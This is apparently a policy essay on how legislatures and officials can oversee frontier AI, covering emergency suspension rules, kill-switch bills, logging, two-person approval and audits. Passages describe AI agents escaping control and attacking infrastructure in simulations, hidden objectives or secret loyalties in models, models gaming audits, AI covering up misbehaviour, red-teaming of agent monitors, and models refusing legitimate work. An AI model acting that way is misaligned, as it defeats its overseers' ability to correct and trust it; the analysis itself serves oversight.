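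Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it. The office cost about $22 million a year when it closed, a little over twice the current budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. A new version would need computers to run models and the right to see the government's test results. Otherwise it would mostly summarise what companies publish. It would inform Congress but have no power to stop anyone, so it would work best attached to a committee with that power.

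Some Republicans want more expertise in the executive branch too. Brian Babin, chairman of the House science committee, supported a bill to establish the testing centre in law and thought it might need more money than colleagues had proposed. That would help the government understand the models, but the centre works for the president, and its reports reach Congress only if the administration sends them or a law requires it.

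### A new federal agency

A new agency is the only proposal here that could directly stop a dangerous model. Representative Ro Khanna has called for one like those that regulate nuclear energy and aviation. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Drug companies need the FDA's permission before they sell a new drug. A similar rule would require AI developers to get approval for frontier systems in advance, but neither politician has published enough detail to show whether it would cover internal use as well as release.

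A new regulator might serve the largest companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to avoid any regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few firms. Their concern is reasonable, because OpenAI can afford far more compliance lawyers than a new competitor can. The Atomic Energy Commission's history also suggests that the regulator should have no duty to promote AI.

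An AI agency's independence would be hard to guarantee. Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to separate the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners without giving a cause. An AI agency could lose its independence in the same way, so Congress would need its own right to the agency's information, even if it had defined the agency's powers well.

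Trump would also have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even united Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. But National Law Review describes disagreements among Democrats over licensing, liability and taxation, along with one proposal for a federal charter like a bank's. It may be more realistic to add smaller duties to the annual defence or spending bills, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

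| Proposal | Power | What creates it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate select committee | Hearings and advice; bills if the Senate allows | A Senate resolution | No decision |
| Joint select committee | Whatever its founding text allows | Agreement of both chambers | Proposal; its backer lost the Senate leadership race |
| Baird's commission | Advice | Normally a law | Proposal |
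| Warner–Rounds commission | Advice on jobs and the economy | A law | Bill lapses January 3 unless enacted |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Studies | Funding under the existing law | Proposal |
| New agency | Binding rules or prior approval | A law and funding | No agreed bill |

### How far AI moves while a commission works

If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 9.5 over the 13 months that the Warner–Rounds commission would take. If the best model could do two-hour tasks when the president signed the bill, the best model at the time of the final report could do 19-hour tasks. Congress would then have the commission's advice, but would still have to pass legislation.

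The 9/11 Commission is a realistic example of how long the whole process takes. About 25 months passed between the law that created it in November 2002 and the law that carried out its main proposals in December 2004, which was quick by Washington's standards. The next table compares three periods using the four-month figure and two slower doubling times for AI capabilities from Fist and colleagues, five months in cybersecurity and seven months in software development.

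| Period | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's first report, 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Warner–Rounds final report, 13 months | 9.5 times | 6.1 times | 3.6 times |
| From commission to law, 25 months | 76 times | 32 times | 12 times |

The 76 is not a forecast, but even 12-fold growth would leave a law that lists particular abilities badly out of date. A list of dangerous tests might be obsolete by the time it was published. Some recommendations would last much longer. For example, a duty to tell Congress about serious incidents would be as useful in 2029 as in 2027.

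Johnson warned of the opposite danger, that Congress would "lose the race to China" if it rushed into emergency regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A hurried technical rule could do harm, but a right to information doesn't slow a training run, so Congress could establish that right early and debate the harder rules later.

### Delegating the details in advance

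A legislature can also deal with its slowness by passing a law once and letting a faster body fill in the details. The European Union did this with its AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervise companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these companies since August 2, 2026.

The Commission can demand documents from a company and evaluate a model itself, including through access to its source code. It can require the company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the most California can claim for one violation of SB 53.

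The law also lets the Commission update which models face the strictest duties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Without a new law, the Commission can change that number or designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to models it has missed. The Commission can therefore respond if researchers find a way to train a dangerous model with far less computing power.

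When the Commission changes the threshold, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, normally have three months to object. Either can block the change alone or revoke the Commission's delegated power to make such changes. Parliament can't overrule an individual fine this way, but the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

The arrangement has been in force for only four months, which is too short to judge whether the Commission will use its strongest powers against a large American company. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared. The first enforcement powers came more than five years after the proposal, so delegation saves time only once a legislature has agreed to it.

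The act also excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It probably does not cover a model that a company uses only internally and never offers to anyone in Europe.

Congress could delegate in much the same way, but it could not copy Parliament's check. American laws once let Congress cancel an executive decision by a vote that the president could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that such a "legislative veto" violates the Constitution. If Congress let an AI agency set thresholds and disliked them, it would have to pass a new law, probably over the president's objection.

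Congress can still legally require a waiting period. The 1954 atomic energy law required agreements to share nuclear technology with other countries to be submitted to the joint committee 30 days before they took effect. An AI law could require the agency to send a committee each new threshold 30 days before it takes effect, with its reasons and the supporting test results. The committee could question the agency in public and have its technical staff look for mistakes. If the agency ignored the committee, Congress could refuse to fund the new rule in the next spending bill. The president could veto that bill, but would then lose the rest of the money in it.

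## Writing rules for emergencies

A legislative committee can take 30 days to examine a new threshold, but a model that is breaking into hospital computer systems requires a faster response. Emergency rules usually let one person act first and explain later. This is dangerous because the same person often also decides whether an emergency exists and when it has ended.

### How long each decision can wait

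A single crisis can involve several decisions with very different deadlines.

| Time available | Decision | What an hour's delay costs | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Cut off a running system | An attack spreads, or thieves finish copying the weights | One person on duty |
| Days | Suspend a planned release | Very little until the release date | A committee |
| Months | Let a suspended model return, or license a new one | Lost use and revenue | A committee, under rules set by a legislature |

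Under the delay calculation, a committee can take over once the system is off, as it can with a halted training run, so the person who stopped the system has no special claim to decide when it restarts. The officials who halted Fable 5 kept that decision for 18 days, which was long enough for someone else to check their evidence.

Officials can also create urgency by setting a deadline themselves. A simple safeguard is to require anyone who uses an emergency power to write down what would probably happen if they waited a day, since an official who can't do this probably doesn't need the power.

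### Ten minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

The US president's control of nuclear weapons is the best-known example of one person deciding alone because time is short. The National Security Council adopted the policy in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that the president can order a launch without the agreement of his military advisers or Congress. Even the defence secretary doesn't confirm the order. His only role is to advise the president if asked, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

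During the Cold War, American planners thought the country could deter a Soviet attack only if it could retaliate promptly. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and detection, briefing and launch use up much of that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information and choose a response.

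Lack of time justifies letting a president launch nuclear weapons alone only when enemy missiles are already on their way. A president who wants to use nuclear weapons first can choose the day, so he has time to consult. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that earlier reforms tried to stop rogue commanders from launching without permission, while today's proposals try to stop an unwise first strike. Most of today's proposals still let the president respond alone to an attack, according to *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

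A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would bar the president from launching a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised nuclear use. The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair supported the idea in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, but pointed out that a war might last for years, so the president could make a terrible decision long after Congress had voted.

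In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Columbia University professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman instead propose that any first use of nuclear weapons require the defence secretary to certify that the order is authentic and the attorney general to certify that it is legal. They argue that this would protect the president's authority as well as limit it, because an impostor would find it harder to send a false order.

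*Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations* considers both proposals and rejects limits on the president. Defenders of the present system worry that allies would trust American protection less if a cabinet member could block an order. The proposal might also fail against a determined president, who appoints both officials and can dismiss them, though doing so takes time and attracts attention.

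Some of the checking can happen years before an emergency. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends a full legal and policy review of every pre-planned nuclear option, so that a president in a hurry chooses from options that lawyers and several departments have already examined. An AI company could likewise decide in advance which servers to disconnect first and which customers, such as hospitals, to warn.

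The comparison with nuclear weapons supports letting one person stop an AI system much more than it supports letting one person start one. Unlike a missile launch, a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, because the company can restart the model. The closest AI equivalents of a nuclear first strike are publishing the weights of a dangerous model and launching an autonomous cyberattack. These actions are hard to undo and rarely have to happen within ten minutes, so a second official should have to approve them.

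### Deference, protocols and expiry dates

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in an emergency. The executive has the best information and can act quickly and in secret, while rules written for the last threat may not fit the next one. They accept that governments make mistakes under pressure, but argue that judges know less about the threat and so may block as many good measures as bad ones. They also doubt that emergency powers usually become permanent. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than law does.

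Their argument about speed is strong, but the one about information applies poorly to frontier AI. Companies usually understand their models better than officials do, and the Department of War based its case against Anthropic partly on a basic error about how the models work. Public opinion also can't do much to restrain a president when the rules and test results are secret.

Stephen Holmes, another law professor, replied to this way of thinking in *In Case of Emergency* (2009). He observed that emergency workers follow fixed rules most carefully when lives are at risk. In one of his examples, two nurses preparing an urgent blood transfusion check the patient's name and blood type. One reads them from the wristband and the other from the bag, then they swap and repeat. This takes a few seconds and prevents a fatal mistake that frightened, hurried people easily make. Holmes thought that having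 to give reasons to someone who might disagree protects a government in much the same way.

Even in a crisis nobody predicted, people can confirm that they are shutting down the right system, save the logs before they wipe a server, and ask one informed person to look for an error. A more detailed protocol could be wrong, because nobody has much experience of an AI system escaping control, whereas nurses have seen thousands of transfusions.

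Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), was more concerned about what happens after the first week. He would let the president act alone only until the legislature could meet and vote. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two months. A second two-month extension would need 60% of the vote, a third 70%, and every later one 80%. An emergency would therefore end unless support for it became very broad. From January, the Democrats' 56 senators could pass the first extension alone, but they would need four Republicans for the second, 14 for the third, and 24 for each one after that.

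Ackerman's proposal works well for broad powers, such as a power to direct every AI company's computers, because a government may want to keep those after the danger has passed. It works less well for suspending one dangerous model, because a model that can help terrorists make a virus doesn't become safer when a quarter of the Senate stops supporting the suspension. For a single model, it makes more sense to require stronger evidence as time passes than to require more votes.

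### The War Powers Resolution

Congress tried to put time limits on presidential wars in 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto. A president who sends troops into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and end the operation within 60 days, unless Congress authorises it or extends the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

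Presidents have usually sent the reports but have often avoided the deadline. The 60 days start when a president submits a report under one particular clause of the law, or when one was due. Presidents therefore write that their reports are "consistent with" the law, without citing that clause. Gerald Ford cited it in 1975, but only after the operation to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* from Cambodia was over.

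When an operation has lasted longer than 60 days, government lawyers have argued that the limit didn't apply. In 1999, the United States bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and the Justice Department said Congress had authorised the bombing by paying for it. In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little risk. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of carrying drugs.

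The deadline in an AI rule should run from an event that outsiders can observe, such as a service going offline, not from the wording of an official's letter. The rule should also define its terms to fit new technology, because the drafters of 1973 were thinking mainly about troops, not drones.

A time limit on an AI suspension would be easier to enforce than the 60-day limit on a war, which relies on the president to stop using forces he still commands. The company controls its own servers and usually wants to restart the model, so it would probably do so once the suspension ended, unless it feared that officials would punish it.

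A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so how well it limits that power also depends on who can renew it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew a national emergency himself each year. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it.

### Emergency powers and deaths in natural disasters

In *Emergencies* (2021), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether emergency powers save lives. They studied natural disasters because governments don't cause earthquakes or storms, although building codes and rescue services affect how many people die. Their data covered 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, with up to 1,511 observations, each for one country in one year. They counted only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand.

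Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each country's constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and what powers it gained by doing so. The score for ease covered who could declare the emergency, who had to agree, and on what grounds. The score for powers covered dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, seizing property and censoring the press. They used regression analysis to test whether these scores predicted deaths in disasters, controlling for the number of people each disaster affected and for population, income, type of government, region and year.

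Disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. The power to suspend rights seemed to explain most of this. How easily an emergency could be declared made no clear difference overall, although easier declarations were also associated with more deaths in earthquakes and floods. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext for other aims. In severe disasters, respect for basic physical rights also fell further where the executive had wider powers.

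Bjørnskov and Voigt interpret the results as causal, but we have good reasons to doubt this. Constitutions rarely change, so the study mostly compares different countries, and those with sweeping emergency powers may also have worse rescue services. The results also didn't depend on whether a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers had caused the extra deaths, most of them should have occurred in declared emergencies.

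Related work gives more reason to worry about abuse. In a chapter on states of emergency, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters when declaring one is easier. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali judged 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. But in *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) report that unlawful emergencies became substantially more likely among democracies during the pandemic. Democratic officials who sincerely want to save lives may break the rules too.

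These studies don't cover anything like an AI emergency, where a delay of minutes might matter more than in a drought. They still give some support for making emergency powers easy to use but narrow. For instance, a rule could let an official quickly suspend one model without gaining power over the company's other products or what the press may report.

### What players did in simulated AI crises

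In 2025, the research organisation RAND ran a two-hour exercise four times, with players in the roles of senior US national security officials. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, a crisis in which AI escapes human control. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

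The players' biggest problem in the first week was working out who had launched the attack. If China had, they wanted to prepare for a war, perhaps over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so they settled on steps that would make sense in either case: protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and drones.

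The players also didn't know how to shut down the riskiest systems without turning off everything. They had no list of those systems, no plan for working with the companies that ran them, and little idea how much economic damage a shutdown would do. In one run, players realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to coordinate a response.

The four runs of the exercise had 50 players in total, 33 of them analysts from RAND or other organisations. The scenario also assumed that the AI had already spread widely, so we can't use the exercise to estimate how likely that is. Its evidence about missing plans is more convincing, since several players had held senior government posts and would have known if such plans existed.

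*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game about a crisis caused by a sudden advance in AI. Players learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and later that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. They had to judge whether these claims were true. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage favoured aggressive action that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures.

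In that scenario, the emergency arose from what people believed about the technology. A company that wants public money has a reason to claim it has reached AGI and that the government must act now. A rule that relaxes the normal checks whenever time is short will reward whoever describes the situation most alarmingly. An independent party should have to test the claim before it triggers emergency powers, even if that takes a few days.

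European officials had similar trouble in exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. The officials spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on its developer's account. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, and found international negotiations too slow to help.

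In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years, and a team can take only two policy actions per turn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports observations by three people who ran the game, drawn from 43 sessions between 2020 and 2024. The government teams mostly reacted to the most recent problem, and agreements that players negotiated in a hurry near the end of the game often collapsed because somebody cheated.

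No team delayed using its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the person running the game offered that choice in almost every session. This is surprising because many players worked on AI safety or were training to. Some groups did pause earlier, before anyone had built such a system, perhaps because it is easier to agree to stop when no one has much to lose yet. Those games often ended better.

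The game is weak evidence of how slow governments are, because its designers built it so that companies race ahead unless governments plan for it. The three people who ran the game also helped design it and wrote the study, and they completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Real companies don't always behave like the players either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when its own tests went badly, though it could keep selling an earlier version.

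### A rule that stops quickly and restarts slowly

Suppose a law lets the head of a government testing centre suspend a model, or one of its functions, without asking anyone first. The law then sets three deadlines.

| Time | Who acts | What keeps the model off | What turns it back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | One official | A written order with reasons | Joint agreement of the official and the committee's chair |
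| 48 hours | The same official | Notice, with the evidence, to the company, the committee and the legislature | Failure to send the notice |
| 7 days | A five-member oversight committee | Fewer than four votes to resume | Four votes to resume, or failure to hold a vote |
| 60 days | The legislature | A majority vote to extend | A vote against extending, or no vote |

One official can stop the model, but restarting it before a deadline takes at least two people. Any two committee members can call the vote, so the chair can't end a suspension by cancelling the meeting. The official can't issue a second order based on the same evidence.

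In the first example, a false alarm, a bank reports on Monday that a model has broken into its network, and the official suspends the model's cybersecurity functions within an hour. On Tuesday, the company receives the bank's logs and recognises the intruder as a security firm that another department of the bank had hired to test its defences. The official and the chair restore the functions on Wednesday. Users have lost the functions for two days, and would have lost them for longer without the 48-hour notice, because the company needed to see the evidence to correct the mistake.

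If the official refuses to admit the mistake, the decision goes to the committee. With the same five independent members as in the earlier voting examples, the four-vote rule restores a safe model at the first vote only 53% of the time, so it would often keep a safe model off for more than a week.

Now suppose the logs show that the model's own agents found a flaw in the bank's software and moved on to two other banks. The official's order stops them within the hour. Five days later, the company incorrectly tells the committee that it has fixed the problem. Under the four-vote rule, the committee would have a 3% chance of wrongly restoring the model at the first vote, but weekly votes on the same evidence would raise that chance to 22% by day 56. As with a refused release, the company should have to show a new fix or new evidence before each further vote.

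Fast review also makes it reasonable to stop a model on weaker evidence. Suppose each day without the model costs its users $10 million, and a suspension would prevent $1 billion of damage in a real attack. If reviewers will correct a false alarm within two days, the suspension costs $20 million, so it is worth ordering when the chance of a real attack is above 2%. If the suspension would last the full 60 days, it costs $600 million, and the chance should be above 60%. An official who knows that nobody will review the order soon ought to hesitate, even though the delay could be disastrous if the attack is real.

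The 60-day vote is the weakest part of the rule, because a dangerous model returns to use if the legislature does nothing. When Congress returned from its recess on September 14, 2026, the House had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, The Straits Times reported. A suspension order issued that day would have expired on November 13, ten days after the election. The law should therefore require the leaders of both chambers to recall their members if necessary, and guarantee a vote without amendments or a filibuster. Counting only the days when Congress is in session would avoid a recall, but could make a mistaken suspension last several months.

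The rule also doesn't help when an official should stop a model and doesn't, perhaps because the president has told her not to. Giving two or three officials in different agencies the same power would help. It would produce more false alarms, but most would last only a few days. An official who wanted to punish a company could still do serious damage in a week, so any official who repeatedly raises false alarms against the same company should lose the power.

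### Bills for a shutdown switch

A suspension order is useless if the company can't carry it out. A bipartisan House bill, co-sponsored by Lieu, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. Representative Ro Khanna has also supported such "kill switches", and President Trump had earlier said he favoured them, according to Hindustan Times. Despite this unusual range of support, the House bill was not close to passing in September, and it will lapse on January 3 unless it becomes law.

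California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, but only the copies under their control, a limit that every such law shares. In the European exercises, officials lost most of their leverage when an openly published rival model appeared in the second half. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights better. This is also part of emergency planning, because developers can't shut down stolen copies either.

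Requiring a company to have a shutdown switch doesn't settle who may order the company to use it. AFP's account of the House bill in The Straits Times mentions only the developer's duty to keep the ability to shut a system down. If the final law goes no further, company leaders will make the decision, and officials who want a shutdown will have to rely on export controls or informal pressure. A president might also use a section of the Communications Act that lets him close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. It is doubtful that this section covers AI data centres, and the question should be settled before an emergency.

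Congress should name the officials who can order a shutdown and the body that reviews the order. It should also limit what they can switch off, because a president could use a broad power to shut down a service his critics rely on. Some players in RAND's loss-of-control exercises raised civil rights concerns about shutdown switches. Others thought the switches for robots might have to be physical, since an AI that had taken over a machine could ignore a software command.

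The law should also require shutdown drills. Once or twice a year, each company could shut down a test copy of its system while an outside inspector times the shutdown and checks that no part keeps running. A company that needs six hours to find every running copy would then discover this while it still has time to fix the problem.

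## Spreading access and recording its use

Shutdown orders and most other rules about a frontier AI system work only if the people with access to the system follow them. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario already had an unrecorded model that refused nothing and a few compliant employees, so he didn't have to break in. Forethought proposes five remedies for this kind of misuse: rules on permitted use, records of requests, a second person's approval, checks for secret loyalties, and access for several institutions.

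Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It expects them to help anyway, partly because some people would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. That is a good reason to expect fewer attempts, but it gives little reason to think the safeguards would stop someone who spends a year planning one.

### Rules on permitted use

The company writes most of these rules in a model specification, a document describing how a model should behave, which developers train the model to follow. Forethought wants specifications to forbid the model from helping anyone evade the company's security or insert a secret loyalty. Contracts with governments could add further limits, such as a ban on partisan use. Military rules could require several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough armed machines to stage a coup. Forethought also suggests,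 more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home.

The main drawback is that models will refuse some legitimate work. A researcher who studies how to detect disloyal models has to train one first, and a model can't easily distinguish her from a plotter. Forethought proposes letting such work go ahead, logging it, and later comparing it with the researcher's official duties.

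A chief executive can rewrite the specification or use a version of the model that ignores it. Companies sometimes make models without safeguards to measure their dangerous abilities. Staff also fine-tune models (train them further) during ordinary research, which can remove the safeguards. Forethought suggests making models without safeguards only for particular tests, and perhaps deleting them afterwards.

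Contracts are harder to change, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. But when Anthropic insisted on two limits in February 2026, the Department of War tried to shut it out of defence work. Such limits will hold only if the company's main competitors insist on them too.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

Forethought also wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help others break it. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and others, makes the fullest case for this. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principal loyally and break the law when it suits him. A human official may refuse an illegal order because he could go to prison, but an AI agent has no such fear, so its developers have to train it to refuse. The paper proposes placing legal duties on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person, and argues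 that these duties matter most where agents exercise government power.

The rule works best when the order is plainly unlawful. If a president tells robots to lock the doors of Congress before a vote, the robots should refuse. But suppose he declares an emergency and orders them to detain 300 people under a statute whose meaning is disputed. His lawyers approve the order, but the opposition's lawyers call it a crime. Forethought accepts that it isn't clear what an AI system should do when the parties make contradictory claims about the law. Davidson warned that standing aside can favour whoever moves first. A model could instead carry on with routine work but wait for a court's ruling before doing anything irreversible, such as using force.

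Even then, someone has to write and interpret the rules. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law, and a company can decide whose interpretation its models accept. A model that only follows the law might also help someone build a secret loyalty into an AI system, unless Congress made that a crime.

The rule still constrains a would-be dictator, because he has to change the law in public before the models will help him. That gives opponents some warning, provided somebody has checked that the models actually refuse.

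### Records of what people ask for

A useful record shows who made a request, which model they used, what they asked for, and how much computing power the request used. A company's security team can collect this automatically. The chief executive could order the team to stop logging or delete the logs, so an outside body should receive copies immediately and investigate any gaps in them.

Storing the records is cheap, but reading them takes time. The records also create legal risk, because a court can order the company to hand them over, so a law may have to require the company to keep them.

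Random checks catch long plots much better than short ones. Suppose reviewers read a random 1% of sessions and recognise misuse whenever they see it. A plot that takes 200 incriminating sessions then has an 87% chance of appearing in the sample, but one that takes ten has less than a 10% chance. Reviewers should read far more of what senior executives ask, since there are few of them and they can do the most damage. An executive might still borrow a subordinate's account. He could also divide a plot into requests that each look like ordinary lobbying, so reviewers need to look for patterns across many sessions.

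The recording system can fail. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, run with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The systems monitor AI agents, not executives, but an executive with a strong hacking model could look for the same flaws. METR also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, so companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

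### A second person's approval

Later review isn't enough for the most dangerous requests. Forethought suggests requiring several people to approve any use of an unguarded model, and requiring more signatures for research projects that use more computing power. Two people would also have to review any code used to develop a model, and separate teams would write its specification, prepare its training data and train it.

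The approvers would normally be employees. If a company gets 50 such requests a day and each takes ten minutes to check, approval takes slightly more than one person's working day. The people waiting also lose time, so a company would want to keep the list of dangerous requests short.

Who picks the second person matters a great deal. Suppose 20 employees can approve requests, and each has a 5% chance of being willing to approve an improper one. An improper request has a 5% chance of passing if a computer assigns the approver at random, but a 64% chance if the chief executive can keep asking until somebody agrees. A refusal should therefore be recorded and bind the other approvers unless the request changes.

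A chief executive could also split a large training job into pieces that each fall below the threshold, or remove approvers who refuse. The worst case would be giving an approver's role to an AI system that obeys him, because the records would still show two approvals. Forethought wants human teams to keep control of separate stages of development even after AI could do all the work.

### Checks for secret loyalties

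An alignment audit looks for hidden goals in a model. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while one that could only query the model failed. Forethought would therefore give auditors the training data and the model's internals, and ideally the training code and its full history of changes.

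Outside auditors should ideally run these checks. If a company won't show them everything, its own staff could do a deeper audit while outsiders do a limited one. But those staff depend on the executive they may have to accuse. Giving outsiders full access could also expose the training data and code, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

A simpler check can show whether anyone has altered a model after training. The company runs the weights through a formula that produces a short digital fingerprint, and several institutions keep copies of it. Any later change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. This check can't detect a loyalty the model acquired during training, so it can't replace the audit.

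A chief executive could weaken an audit by withholding part of the code, or by training the model to recognise the audit and behave well during it. To find such gaps, Forethought wants a test team to try to plant a loyalty in the model under realistic conditions. If the team succeeds undetected, the company knows its audits aren't good enough yet.

### Whether overseers need equally strong AI

Forethought would share powerful AI with several institutions, on terms that vary by ability. It would make most abilities public. It would give political strategy tools to employees, auditors and all political parties, even if the tools were too disruptive to publish. Hacking tools would go first to the people who secure critical systems. Military tools would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee them. The developer would run the service, and the recipients would need money,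 secure rooms and trained staff. A chief executive could undermine the arrangement by giving the others an older model and keeping the best one.

Auditors have the strongest claim to equal access to AI, because the model they are checking may be trying to deceive them. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how much auditors already depend on AI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident. Better AI and more time would have helped them.

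Legislatures need strong AI for some jobs. A president could use an advanced system to find gaps in hundreds of statutes, and a committee's lawyers would struggle to keep up without a similar tool. But Congress doesn't need an equally capable model to ask whether an incident happened or to refuse funds. Courts need strong AI least, because a judge can rely partly on the two sides to expose each other's mistakes. But a judge can rely on them only if a citizen suing the government can get help as good as the government's own.

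The president, Congress and the auditors should all avoid relying on one developer, because if they all use the same secretly loyal model, it can mislead them all at once. Spreading access gives thieves more places to attack. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to reach public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models will be a much more attractive target.

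### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

In 2026, companies gave defenders first access to their most dangerous hacking abilities, roughly as Forethought recommends. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. It named about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million worth of free use.

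Anthropic chose the recipients, broadly by how much other people depend on an organisation's software. This is sensible, since one repair to Linux protects millions of computers. But a hospital that was left out could not appeal to anyone. The company discussed the model's abilities with federal officials, whose June order against Mythos 5 showed how much power they had over access.

OpenAI's equivalent programme is Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. At the launch in September, OpenAI limited the model's full abilities to a small group of testers and said it would widen access through Daybreak, with looser safeguards for those it admitted. It already let security professionals apply for fewer restrictions by proving their identity and showing that their work was defensive. An application process is fairer than an invitation because people unknown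 to the company can apply, though OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

The government's say over these lists is informal, like its request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6. Neither programme was meant to prevent a coup, and the partners Anthropic named at launch were companies and a software foundation, with no courts or legislatures among them. Forethought would also restrict access within the developer, where people well placed to plant a secret loyalty, including executives, shouldn't be among the first to get the hacking tools.

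### One national project or several rivals

If a country had only one frontier project, it could concentrate its guards and inspectors in one place, and the developers would have no domestic rival to race against. But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* guesses, with great uncertainty, that centralising would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

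The disagreement depends on how much harder spies would try to steal from a single project. Suppose they have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one project. With five projects, the chance that at least one loses its weights in a given year is 41%. A single project would be safer from theft unless its own risk were about four times as high, which is possible because a foreign government would know which project to target.

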